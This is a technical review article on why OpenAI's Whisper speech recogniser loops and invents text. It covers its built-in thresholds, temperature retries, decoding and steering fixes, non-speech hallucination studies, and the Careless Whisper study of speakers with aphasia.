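Text-only language models also loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) used beam search to have GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages, continue a news story. It produced the name of a Mexican university again and again. They then repeated a phrase such as "I don't know" and found that the probability the model gave to each word rose with every repetition. This happened with the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including random strings of words.

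Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect more systematically. They took 1,000 sentences each from books, Wikipedia and a random-word generator, and repeated each sentence 100 times. They fed the repetitions to a language model trained on Wikipedia and compared each token's probability with that of the same token in the first copy.

After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher in sentences that were initially more probable. Greedy decoding and beam search favour probable sentences, so the sentences they produce are the most likely to loop.

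Xu and colleagues think the models learn a shortcut. Text often repeats names and set phrases, so when the last few words have occurred before, the word that followed them is usually a good guess for the next one. After "I love oranges. I love", the guess is "oranges". People rarely repeat whole sentences (only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text repeated the one before), but the model copies them anyway, and each copy gives it another example to copy from.

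In the earlier example, the looped tokens reach a probability of 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for all other tokens together, including the end token. Greedy decoding therefore cannot leave the loop unless the audio changes these probabilities.

Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is less of a problem in tasks such as translation, because the input limits what the output can be. Speech limits the output even more, but during a pause there is no speech to limit it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Dialog before long pause gets repeated over and over again by Whisper*, a user reports that Whisper kept repeating "This is a test." after the speaker had stopped, and repeated it more often when the pause was longer. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) traces many of Whisper's loops to a single attention head, so most of the tendency to repeat may come from a small part of the network.

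### The built-in safeguards

Radford and colleagues list repetition loops, missing words at the start or end of a window, and transcripts unrelated to the audio among Whisper's limitations. Their program computes three scores for each window and compares them with fixed thresholds.

| Score | Default threshold | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | above 2.4 | Decodes the window again |
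| Average log probability | below −1.0 | Decodes the window again |
| No-speech probability | above 0.6, with average log probability below −1.0 | Leaves the window out of the transcript |

The **compression ratio** is the length of a text divided by its compressed length, as Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* explains. Compression software shortens a text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. An example in OpenAI's *Create transcription* gives a ratio of 1.24 for an ordinary sentence about a beach. A window that contains one phrase dozens of times scores far above 2.4.

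A shorter loop after normal speech can pass the compression check. Suppose a window contains 400 characters of real speech, which compress to 250 bytes, followed by a 25-character phrase written eight times. The loop adds 200 characters but only about 25 compressed bytes, so the ratio is 600 / 275, or about 2.2, and the program accepts the text. The ratio is also calculated separately for each window. GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast for which Whisper invented YouTube-style closing lines and often repeated one line for the last several minutes. If each window contains such a line only once, no window looks repetitive.

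**Average log probability** is the score divided by length, described in the section on length bias. The threshold of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37, and the beach sentence scores −0.29. The check catches transcripts made of improbable guesses. It misses loops, which raise the average. It also misses skipped speech, because a decoder that transcribes the first 12 seconds well and then stops has a good average for the words it wrote. None of the three scores measures how much of the audio the transcript covers.

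The **no-speech probability** is the probability that the decoder gives to the no-speech token at the start of the window. Radford and colleagues found it unreliable alone, so the program skips a window only if this probability is high and the average log probability is low. The combination fails when the decoder gives a high probability to a stock phrase over silence. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), large-v3's output passed the two default thresholds on 86.8% of test clips without speech. Each window also has only one no-speech probability, so it cannot mark a 15-second pause in a window that also contains speech.

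Combining the three scores does not help much either. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier trained on all three detected hallucinations in earnings calls poorly.

### Retries at rising temperature

When one of the first two scores fails, the program decodes the window again with some randomness. The first attempt uses temperature 0, which means that it always prefers the most probable tokens. OpenAI's command-line program runs a beam search with five candidates at this stage. The retries draw tokens at random, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and stop at the first result that passes. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score u is proportional to

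exp(u / T)

A temperature of 1.0 leaves the decoder's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens.

The low temperatures are unlikely to break an established loop. If the next looped token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, the chance of drawing the alternative is about one in ten billion at a temperature of 0.2, about one in 2,100 at 0.6, and one in 100 at 1.0. Over 100 tokens at temperature 1.0, the decoder has a 63% chance of leaving the loop at least once.

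Retries are more likely to break a loop that began partway through the window, because each one starts the window over and may choose different words before the loop takes hold. If the loop came from an earlier window, every retry receives the same looped text, which influences it from the start. But if the program accepts a result from a temperature above 0.5, it does not pass that result, or any text before it, to the next window. In the Atlanta interview, accepting a retry at 0.6 or higher in the first window would have kept the loop out of the second.

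If the attempt at temperature 1.0 also fails, the program keeps that transcript. According to a comment by Whisper's creators, quoted by the GDELT Project, output at the higher temperatures is less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. Sampling at these temperatures is random, so two runs on the same recording can give different transcripts.

The GDELT Project switched the retries off to stop this variation, as Whisper's creators had suggested. The transcripts then stayed the same from run to run, but repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast.

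In an early version of the program, a high no-speech probability cancelled the retry, even for a very repetitive window. The program then left the window out only if its average log probability was low, which is rare for a loop. A loop over a silent passage could therefore enter the transcript without a second attempt. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected the rule so that a high no-speech probability cancels the retry only when the average log probability is low.

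Radford and colleagues tested the safeguards by adding them one at a time. On the seven sets of long recordings, greedy decoding alone had an average error rate of 11.0%. Beam search lowered this to 10.6%, the no-speech rule to 10.2% and earlier text to 10.0%. Radford and colleagues call the retries crucial for long recordings, but adding them changed nothing on any of the seven sets. However, they added the retries before the earlier text, and without that text a loop cannot spread to the next window, so it does much less damage. The averages may therefore understate what the retries do in the full program.

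Radford and colleagues chose beam search because greedy decoding looped more often, but *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found more hallucinations with larger beams.

### Whisper-CD

Whisper-CD, by Ahn and colleagues, tries to weaken loops as the decoder chooses each token, instead of checking for them afterwards. It needs no training and uses contrastive decoding, which compares the decoder's scores for the real audio with its scores for a deliberately degraded version. A token that scores just as well on the degraded audio probably comes from the language prior or from the text already written, so the method lowers its score.

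With a single degraded version, the new score of a token at step t is

ℓᶜᴰₜ = (1 + α) ℓᶜˡᵉᵃⁿₜ − α ℓᵈᵉᵍʳᵃᵈᵉᵈₜ

Here ℓ is the decoder's score for the token before it is converted into a probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that in the second window of the interview, the real audio gives "so" a score of 6 and "well" a score of 5. Greedy decoding would choose "so" and continue the loop. The degraded audio also gives "so" a score of 6, because that word comes from the repeated text, but gives "well" only 1. With α = 1, "so" scores 2 × 6 − 6 = 6 and "well" scores 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, so the decoder writes "well".

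Whisper-CD uses three degraded versions of each window, which Ahn and colleagues chose to imitate different failures:

- random noise added to the audio, which hides the fine detail of the sounds and shows what the decoder writes when it is unsure;
- complete silence, which shows what it writes from the text alone, including its stock phrases;
- the audio moved seven seconds earlier, with the first seven seconds cut off and silence added at the end, which shows what it writes when text and audio are out of step.

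The method combines the three scores by taking the logarithm of the average of their exponentials:

ℓᶜᴰₜ = (1 + α) ℓᶜˡᵉᵃⁿₜ − α log( ⅓ Σₖ exp ℓₖ,ₜ )

The sum runs over the three versions, and the largest score contributes most. All versions use the same transcript so far, so the decoder can process them together.

Ahn and colleagues tested five sets of long English recordings, 46 hours in all. They gave the decoder the earlier text and used greedy decoding for both the baseline and Whisper-CD. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

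| Recordings | large-v3, greedy | large-v3, Whisper-CD | large-v3-turbo, greedy | large-v3-turbo, Whisper-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAAL (interviews) | 208.76 | 45.77 | 38.75 | 14.43 |
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | 44.95 | 19.86 | 30.63 | 25.71 |
| Earnings-22 (company calls) | 520.94 | 57.08 | 33.25 | 16.16 |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 66.42 | 25.62 | 12.93 | 10.11 |
| REV-16 (podcasts) | 173.69 | 21.38 | 19.82 | 14.81 |

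Whisper-CD lowered the error rate in every case. With large-v3-turbo on CORAAL, its error rate was 14.43%, compared with 22.65% for beam search with five candidates. On the TED talks, beam search had an error rate of 17.50%, which was worse than greedy decoding. Whisper-CD generated 147 tokens a second, compared with 99 for beam search. With large-v3, it also took less time than greedy decoding because it spent less time generating repeated text.

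Large-v3 remained much worse than large-v3-turbo, although it has the larger decoder. Ahn and colleagues suggest that its loops become too strong for the correction to break. In the example above, if "so" scored 14 with both the real and the degraded audio, its corrected score would still be 14 and would still beat the 9 for "well". They also suspect that a stronger decoder relies more on the earlier text. Large-v3 did better on separate short clips, which have no earlier text. Zolkepli tested 20 clips in each of 58 languages, also with greedy decoding, and found loops in 4.7% of clips with large-v3-turbo and 0.9% with large-v3.

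The gains for Whisper-CD are somewhat overstated because the table uses the best value of α for each set of recordings. For turbo, this was 1.0 on CORAAL, 0.5 on Earnings-22 and 1.5 on the TED talks. With α at 1.0 throughout, the error rates would be 14.43%, 17.70% and 11.65%, still below greedy decoding. Using all three degraded versions was not always necessary, since the shifted audio alone gave 15.54% on Earnings-22, slightly better than the combination. On the TED talks, however, silence alone raised the error rate to 21.62%.

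The choice of baseline matters more, because Ahn and colleagues switched off the retries to isolate the effect of their method. Their baseline used greedy decoding and conditioned on earlier text with no protection against loops, so figures such as 521% do not describe Whisper in default use. Radford and colleagues measured 12.6% on Earnings-22 with every safeguard on, though they used large-v2 and a larger selection of calls. Ahn and colleagues did not compare Whisper-CD with the default program, so their results do not show how much it would help when the retries are on.

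Decoding settings can distort results on short clips in the same way. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) reports a character error rate of 103.57% for Whisper's small model on speech from people with dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow. The clips averaged 2.4 seconds, but greedy decoding could produce up to 200 tokens for each. Using beam search, blocking repeated three-token sequences and limiting output length according to clip duration lowered the rate by 26 points. A low fixed limit would have cut off the transcripts of the longest clips, which lasted more than 18 seconds.

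Some products run without the safeguards. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, offers none of Whisper's three thresholds and no setting for passing on earlier text. Developers who use it avoid loops that spread between windows but have to add their own checks for loops within a window.

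## Whisper on audio without speech

Whisper can invent text even when the audio contains no speech and there is no earlier loop to copy. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues at the AGH University of Krakow, who later compiled *HALAS*, ran large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The correct transcript of each recording is empty, so they could count any words in the output as hallucination.

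Most of the recordings (253,278) came from AudioSet, a collection of short YouTube clips. FSD50K and UrbanSound8K, two collections of everyday sounds, supplied 29,074 and 8,733, and MUSAN, a set of noises, supplied 931. The group added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. They left out everything whose labels suggested speech or singing. They also left out all music, because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs.

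Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 (40.3%) of the recordings, and about one in eleven of these transcripts looped. With the loops removed, a few short texts dominated.

| Transcript | Share of all hallucinated transcripts (%) |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76 |
| thanks for watching | 10.32 |
| so | 3.80 |
| thank you for watching | 2.58 |
| the | 2.50 |
| you | 2.24 |
| I'm not sure what I'm doing here | 0.54 |
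| subtitles by the Amara.org community | 0.46 |

The ten most frequent texts made up half of the total. About 40,000 texts occurred only once, and some were obscene.

The type of sound had only a limited influence on Whisper's output. Across six categories, from natural sounds to machines, Whisper produced text for between 31% and 49% of clips. It looped most often on animal noises, repeating words such as "bark" and "woof". The group also cut or extended 200 recordings to different lengths, and fewer than a third of the hallucinated transcripts matched the one for the original recording. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of these recordings at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the AudioSet clips in the category comparison were also ten seconds long and Whisper produced text for about 41% of them.

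### Deleting the stock phrases

If Whisper keeps inventing the same phrases, a program could delete them from its transcripts, but it might also delete real speech, since people do say things like "thank you". The Krakow group therefore listed a phrase for deletion only if it occurred more than four times in their tests and a separate language model gave it a log probability below −10. The list includes "thanks for watching" (−13.32) but not the most common hallucination, "thank you" (−9.22), and it contains two of the ten most frequent texts.

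To test how the sounds affect Whisper's transcription of real speech, the group took 80 clips of people reading aloud, about ten seconds each, which Whisper had transcribed correctly. They added sounds before the speech, after it or both. They counted a transcript as hallucinated if it contained a loop or a listed phrase, so their count misses any other invented text.

Hallucinations were detected in 0.3% of transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. The rate rose noticeably once a file was longer than Whisper's 30-second window, when the program has to decode more than once. Overall, the rate was nearly as high with silence (17.1%) as with sound (21.1%). After sounds, 80% of the detected cases were loops, while after silence, 68% contained a listed phrase.

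In the last test, the group added sounds that they had not used to build the list. The word error rate was 104.8% without any repair, 17.1% after removing loops and listed phrases, 8.0% after cutting out non-speech with VAD before transcription, and 6.5% with both methods. Detected hallucinations necessarily fell to zero with the list, because the program deletes exactly what the test counts. The word error rate is better evidence, but it doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of loop removal. Loop removal probably accounts for most of the improvement, since about 70% of the detected cases were loops, which add far more words than a short sign-off.

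A phrase list built from fewer sounds removes much less invented text on its own. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) collected frequent phrases from 1,200 clips of environmental sounds. Deleting these phrases from transcripts lowered the share of UrbanSound8K clips with text from 76.08% to 75.41%. Zolkepli merged several public lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On 4,421 real clips without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's transcripts exactly matched a phrase on this list. But so did roughly a fifth of transcripts of clips with speech from the same sources, so a match is weak evidence of invented text unless the clip is already known to contain no speech.

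### Where the phrases come from

When the audio contains no speech, the decoder relies mostly on its language prior. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) found that the decoder acts as a weak language model on its own. In the model card for Whisper large-v3, OpenAI similarly hypothesizes that the models hallucinate because they try to predict the next word while transcribing the audio.

This explains why the invented text is fluent. The particular phrases reflect the web transcripts from which the decoder learned its prior. Many online videos end by thanking the viewers. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" credits the volunteers of a subtitling site, and it appears on screen although nobody says it. If a training segment pairs such a credit with only closing music, the decoder learns to write the credit when it receives music.

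Radford and colleagues included segments without speech in Whisper's training but sampled them at a reduced rate, which left fewer examples where the correct output was no text. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) mentions a lack of such examples as one hypothesis for Whisper's hallucinations. The developers of the Swedish versions therefore added 100 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts, to their training data.

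Large-v3 may also have learned some phrases from large-v2. OpenAI trained large-v3 on one million hours of web audio and four million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. In Zolkepli's tests, however, large-v2 wrote words for 98.8% of 1,168 non-speech sounds and large-v3 for 89.9%, so there is no sign that training on large-v2's transcripts made the problem worse.

### Mismatched transcripts in training

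Web transcripts can differ from their audio in ways other than credits. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) collected three million hours of English audio with transcripts to reproduce Whisper's training with public data. Some transcripts were unrelated to the audio, some covered only part of it, and some were out of sync with it. The researchers compared each transcript with one produced by a speech recogniser and discarded those that differed too much. This removed 54.8% of the two million hours they tested it on, and lowered a small model's average word error rate from 37.2% to 20.7%. Removing only transcripts in which a line repeated the previous one lowered it to 22.7%. Some discarded transcripts may have been correct, since recognisers make mistakes, and the word error rate does not show how many errors were hallucinations.

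Frieske and Shi tested the connection by adding faulty pairs to the training data. They trained a small recogniser on 104,014 utterances from audiobooks, then four more, each on the same utterances plus a different set of 10,000 pairs in which the text did not match the speech. The sets differed in whether the recordings, the texts or both were repeated. The table gives each recogniser's average word error rate on four test sets and the main effect the researchers observed.

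| Added pairs | Word error rate (%) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | |
| Different recordings, each with a different wrong text | 13.9 | More invented sentences when noise comes first |
| Repeated recordings, each time with a different wrong text | 12.2 | Little change |
| Different recordings, all with a few repeated texts | 27.4 | Copies of the repeated texts |
| Ten wrong pairs, repeated many times | 15.4 | Loops |

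At this level, hallucinations made up 1–2% of the test sets for most of the models and 8% for the one trained on a few repeated texts. The patterns became clear when Frieske and Shi doubled the number of faulty pairs.

They also put one second of loud random noise in front of each test utterance. This made the recogniser trained on different recordings with different wrong texts hallucinate more, and most of the sentences it invented were not copies of training texts. Noise spread over the whole utterance caused mishearings instead. Without the added noise, this recogniser differed little from the others. Its word error rate was lower than that of the model that mainly looped, so that measure would not have identified it as the most likely to invent sentences.

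Of the kinds of faulty training data in Frieske and Shi's experiments, many recordings paired with a few repeated texts most closely resemble the case of Whisper's sign-offs, since thousands of videos end with different sounds and the same words of thanks. However, Frieske and Shi tested their models on speech and chose the amount of bad data to provoke errors. Their results make faulty transcripts a plausible cause of Whisper's stock phrases, but we can't tell from them how much such transcripts contribute.

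The same thing has happened by accident. According to *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026), an early version of the system learned to invent fluent continuations from about 40,000 training examples with poorly matching transcripts. The developers then began checking that the word count was plausible for the length of the audio and that the text could be aligned with the sound. They report no hallucinations in their tests since.

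### Retraining three groups of attention heads

Retraining Whisper on cleaner data would be expensive, so several groups have tried to change a small part of it instead. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of large-v3's decoder that produces text when the input is noise. Each of the decoder's 32 layers runs 20 attention computations, called heads, in parallel. They studied the self-attention heads, which relate each token to the earlier tokens and do not use the audio vectors directly.

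Their test used the 8,732 clips of UrbanSound8K, which last up to four seconds and include street music and air conditioners. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of them, and the text was "so" for 55.2%. A CTC recogniser produced text for only 13.52%, as might be expected, since CTC can always output a blank.

Wang and colleagues then switched off the heads one number at a time, with each number covering 32 heads, one in each layer. Switching off head 1 lowered the rate by more than 30 points. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on the easier LibriSpeech test set from 2.12% to 3.57%. Switching off head 0 as well made both figures worse. The numbering is arbitrary, so heads that share a number have no special connection, which may explain why the effects of switching off different numbers did not simply add up.

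The group retrained the heads instead, to keep their contribution to ordinary recognition. They froze the rest of Whisper and trained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. After five passes through this data, the model produced output for 15.51% of clips, and the number of transcripts longer than five tokens had fallen from 742 to 91. The word error rate on the two LibriSpeech test sets rose by less than 0.1 points.

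The restriction matters because retraining the whole decoder on the same data raised the word error rate on speech to 100%, the same as for an empty transcript. The retrained model produced text for only 0.01% of noise clips.

Wang and colleagues chose the heads and the number of passes using the same UrbanSound8K clips on which they report the improvement, so the rate on other sounds may be higher.

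### Steering the encoder

Another approach leaves all of Whisper's parameters alone and alters the vectors that it computes while transcribing. Each number in an encoder vector usually contributes to several unrelated properties of the sound, which makes it hard to change one property alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a vector h as a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list:

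z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ keeps only the strongest entries. For large-v3, the list has 10,240 entries, and 50 are active at a time. Because so few are active, each entry, or feature, tends to stand for something recognisable. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of Whisper's encoder and found features for environmental noise, laughter and whispering.

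For *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues used these autoencoders to search for features linked to hallucination. They divided 61,896 non-speech clips into those whose output passed Whisper's no-speech and log-probability thresholds and those that Whisper rejected. A simple classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from the features, and its weights showed which features mattered most. During transcription, the method shifts those features:

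z′ = z + α s ⊙ z̄

The vector s contains −1 for features associated with hallucination, +1 for features associated with correct rejection, and 0 for all others. The vector z̄ gives each feature's average strength, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and α sets the size of the shift. The autoencoder then turns z′ back into an encoder vector, which the decoder uses as its input.

Shifting 25 features in the last encoder layer of Whisper small cut the hallucination rate on 26,963 test clips from 72.63% to 14.11%. For large-v3, shifting ten features in each of two encoder layers cut it from 86.88% to 27.33%. Because these changes affect only the encoder, Aparin, Popov and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations do not arise in the decoder alone, and that the encoder's vectors for noise already differ depending on whether the decoder will produce text.

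Speech recognition worsened more than with Calm-Whisper. With the settings that gave 27.33%, large-v3's word error rate rose from 2.11% to 3.70% on one LibriSpeech set and from 4.02% to 7.58% on the other. Shifting features in the last layer alone was almost as effective, at 29.03%, and raised the error rates only to 2.38% and 4.87%. The increase was far larger for Chinese. The character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.29% to 59.92% with two layers, and for Whisper small from 21.96% to 79.01%. The group suspects that the autoencoders had seen no Chinese speech in training and so distorted it.

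The reported rate also depends on Whisper's thresholds for discarding text. A steered model may still write text for a noise, but with scores that now lead the program to discard it. Software without those thresholds, such as vLLM, would keep the text.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead modify the decoder's internal vectors. They compared the vectors from non-speech clips that produced text with those from clips that did not, and calculated the few directions in which the two sets differed most. During transcription, they remove the vectors' components along those directions. The gated version does this only if Whisper's first attempt gives a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. The table gives the rates for large-v3, in per cent, before and after each repair.

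| Repair | UrbanSound8K clips with text | Word error rate, easier LibriSpeech set | Word error rate, harder LibriSpeech set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 99.97 → 24.10 | 2.12 → 3.57 | 4.07 → 5.98 |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained (Calm-Whisper) | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 | 4.07 → 4.13 |
| Steering, last encoder layer | 95.98 → 30.68 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 4.02 → 4.87 |
| Steering, two encoder layers | 95.98 → 19.88 | 2.11 → 3.70 | 4.02 → 7.58 |
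| Gated removal in the decoder | 76.08 → 2.74 | 4.06 → 6.17 | 5.87 → 6.57 |

Every group ran large-v3 on the same clips, but the starting rates differ because the groups counted differently. Wang and colleagues counted every transcript that was not empty. Aparin, Popov and colleagues left out clips that failed both of Whisper's thresholds, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left out any clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6. The rate can also depend on whether a transcript containing only a full stop counts. On 42 clips of room noise, Zolkepli found words in 61.9% of large-v3's transcripts but some output in all of them. The low final rate in the last row of the table is partly due to a stricter filter. Together with the gated repair, that filter discarded 2.86% of the clips in the easier LibriSpeech set, where every clip contains speech.

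### What a test without speech leaves out

A recogniser that never outputs text gets a perfect score on non-speech audio, so every group also measured the word error rate on LibriSpeech. But LibriSpeech clips are audiobook readings cut closely around the speech, and they rarely contain phrases such as "thanks for watching". A repaired model could do well on both tests and still delete a short phrase like this when someone really said it.

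Zolkepli tested for this by using text-to-speech programs to make 6,267 clips of the stock phrases in 83 languages. One of the models was a Malaysian version of large-v3-turbo whose training data included non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But it transcribed only 41.1% of the spoken phrases correctly, compared with 68.0% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips with deliberately repeated speech.

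Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 training clips of spoken stock phrases. Without these clips, the share of spoken phrases transcribed correctly fell from 69.8% to about 60% or less in every configuration. The best model trained with them raised that share to 82.7%, and the share of real clips without speech for which it produced words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. Part of the gain on spoken phrases may come from familiar synthetic voices, because the same programs generated the training and test clips. Nobody has run the spoken-phrase test on Calm-Whisper or the steered models, so how well they transcribe such phrases is unknown.

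Tests on non-speech audio also cannot measure how often Whisper hallucinates in ordinary recordings, because that depends on how much of the audio contains no speech. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and kept those in which it repeated a token at least six times, or wrote words where a voice activity detector found no speech. The share was 54.70% for AudioSet, 2.94% for recorded meetings, 0.39% for company earnings calls and 0.05% for speeches in the European Parliament. It was only 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube videos, because its clips are cut to the speech. This method could not detect a fluent sentence invented in the middle of real speech, and short clips provide little evidence about long pauses within a conversation, which are common in interviews with people who have aphasia.

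## Interviews with people who have aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. More than 30% of stroke patients have it, according to Davudova and Gruia's *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025). People with aphasia may pause for a long time, repeat words, fill gaps with "uh" and make false starts, such as "sch-" before "school". Speech recognisers make many ordinary mistakes on such speech. *AphaVoice* (2026), which describes a program that imitates aphasic speech, cites earlier research that found word error rates of 20% to 60%.

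In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether Whisper also invents text for these speakers. They used AphasiaBank, a research collection of recorded interviews. The interviewers ask people about their lives and have them retell a fairy tale such as Cinderella or describe a series of pictures. A control group without aphasia answers the same questions, so the two groups talk about much the same things.

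The researchers took nearly 40 hours of English recordings from 437 people and cut them into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. The 5,335 segments spoken by people with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words. The control group's 7,805 segments averaged 7.8 seconds and 16 words.

### Running Whisper twice

Koenecke and colleagues looked for invented text by comparing two Whisper transcripts of each segment, because invented text often changes from one run to the next while the rest of the transcript stays much the same. Comparing Whisper's output with AphasiaBank's human transcripts would have turned up every mishearing as well. The researchers sent the segments to OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May, with default settings and the language set to English. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and in which Whisper had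 written more than the speaker said. They then checked these segments by hand.

In one segment the speaker says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts begin "Take the bread and add butter", which is a mishearing. They then continue with invented text, about softened butter in a large mixing bowl in the April transcript and about two or three sticks to dip in egg wash in the May transcript.

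Koenecke and colleagues had left the temperature at its default of 0, which should make the output almost the same each time. They suggested that the variation might come from Whisper relying too much on language modelling. The retries described earlier, which draw tokens at random, are a simpler explanation.

If so, the method mainly finds text from windows that Whisper had to decode again. Text that passes Whisper's checks on the first attempt, as its stock phrases over silence often do, would usually be the same in both runs, so the method would miss it. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that they missed hallucinations that were identical in both runs. They also left out text in the wrong language because they could not easily tell which of it was invented. Their figures are therefore probably too low.

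### How often Whisper invented text

Whisper hallucinated on 187 segments (1.4%), in both runs for 125 of them and in one run for the other 62. That makes 312 hallucinated transcripts out of 26,280 (1.2%). In most of the published examples, Whisper transcribes the speaker's sentence almost perfectly and then adds to it.

If about 1% of sentences contain invented text, many complete interviews will contain some. In Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* (2024), the linguist Mark Liberman calculates that an interview of 100 sentences would have a 37% chance of containing no invented text (0.99¹⁰⁰). At the 1.7% rate that Koenecke and colleagues found for speakers with aphasia, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that each sentence is affected independently. As a reader commented, hallucinations may cluster in a few poor recordings, in which case more interviews would be free of them.

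Koenecke and colleagues sorted the 312 transcripts by the harm that the invented text might do:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes;
- 13% contained invented names, places, relationships or illnesses;
- 8% contained what the researchers call false authority, such as the language of video presenters, thanks to viewers or links to websites.

Some transcripts belonged to more than one category, and 38% belonged to at least one. When a speaker describing a picture story said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". After "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", it wrote "Thank you for watching!"

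These examples differ greatly in how much harm they could do if someone relied on them. The researchers judged only this potential harm and did not check whether any transcript had hurt anyone. Some employers, for example, use software that transcribes video interviews and scores the applicants. An applicant with aphasia could score lower because Whisper invented a violent sentence. People who are deaf or hard of hearing are at particular risk because they cannot check Whisper's captions against the sound.

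### The role of pauses

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). The gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% against 1.2%, between speakers of similar age, gender, race and education.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contribute to hallucinations, because the decoder then has only background noise to work with. They measured pauses with voice activity detection. Pauses and very faint speech took up 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia and 15% in the control group. Across both groups, they took up 29% of the average segment on which Whisper hallucinated and 26% of the average segment on which it didn't.

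Most of that difference reflects which group the speakers belonged to. Among speakers with aphasia, pauses made up 42.4% of hallucinated segments and 40.6% of the rest. In the control group, the shares were 16.2% and 15.4%. A statistical model that considered several factors together still linked a larger share of pauses to more hallucination. It estimates that going from the control group's average share to that of the speakers with aphasia raises the odds of hallucination by about 28%, and that each additional spoken word in a sentence raises them by about 6%.

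Pauses do not explain the whole gap. In the appendix, Koenecke and colleagues compare segments that also had similar shares of pauses and similar speaking rates. Whisper still hallucinated more often for speakers with aphasia, at about 2% against 0.6%. (The appendix prints these as 0.02% and 0.006%, but with 2,352 segments those rates would amount to less than one segment in either group.) Something else in aphasic speech, perhaps false starts or unclear sounds, probably contributes.

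The researchers did not alter the recordings, so they could show that pauses and hallucinations are correlated but not that one causes the other. The Krakow group later added silence and noise to clean speech, and their experiment is better evidence that gaps in speech cause hallucinations.

### Other services and a later test

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, and another service could do well on all 187 and still invent text elsewhere in the 13,140. The result shows that a recogniser could process this audio without inventing text, but it does not give a hallucination rate for the other services.

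In December 2023 the researchers ran Whisper on the 187 segments again. It hallucinated on 12, nine from speakers with aphasia and three from the control group. Some improvement was likely even if Whisper had not changed, because invented text varies from run to run and the researchers had selected segments where it had appeared. However, Whisper had hallucinated on two-thirds of the segments in both spring runs, so chance alone cannot explain a fall to 6%. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the fall to updates that OpenAI made in late November. They also tested 250 segments drawn at random from the full set, mostly from speakers with aphasia, and found one new hallucination, in which Whisper invented a person called Dorothy Maxwell.

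### Stuttered speech

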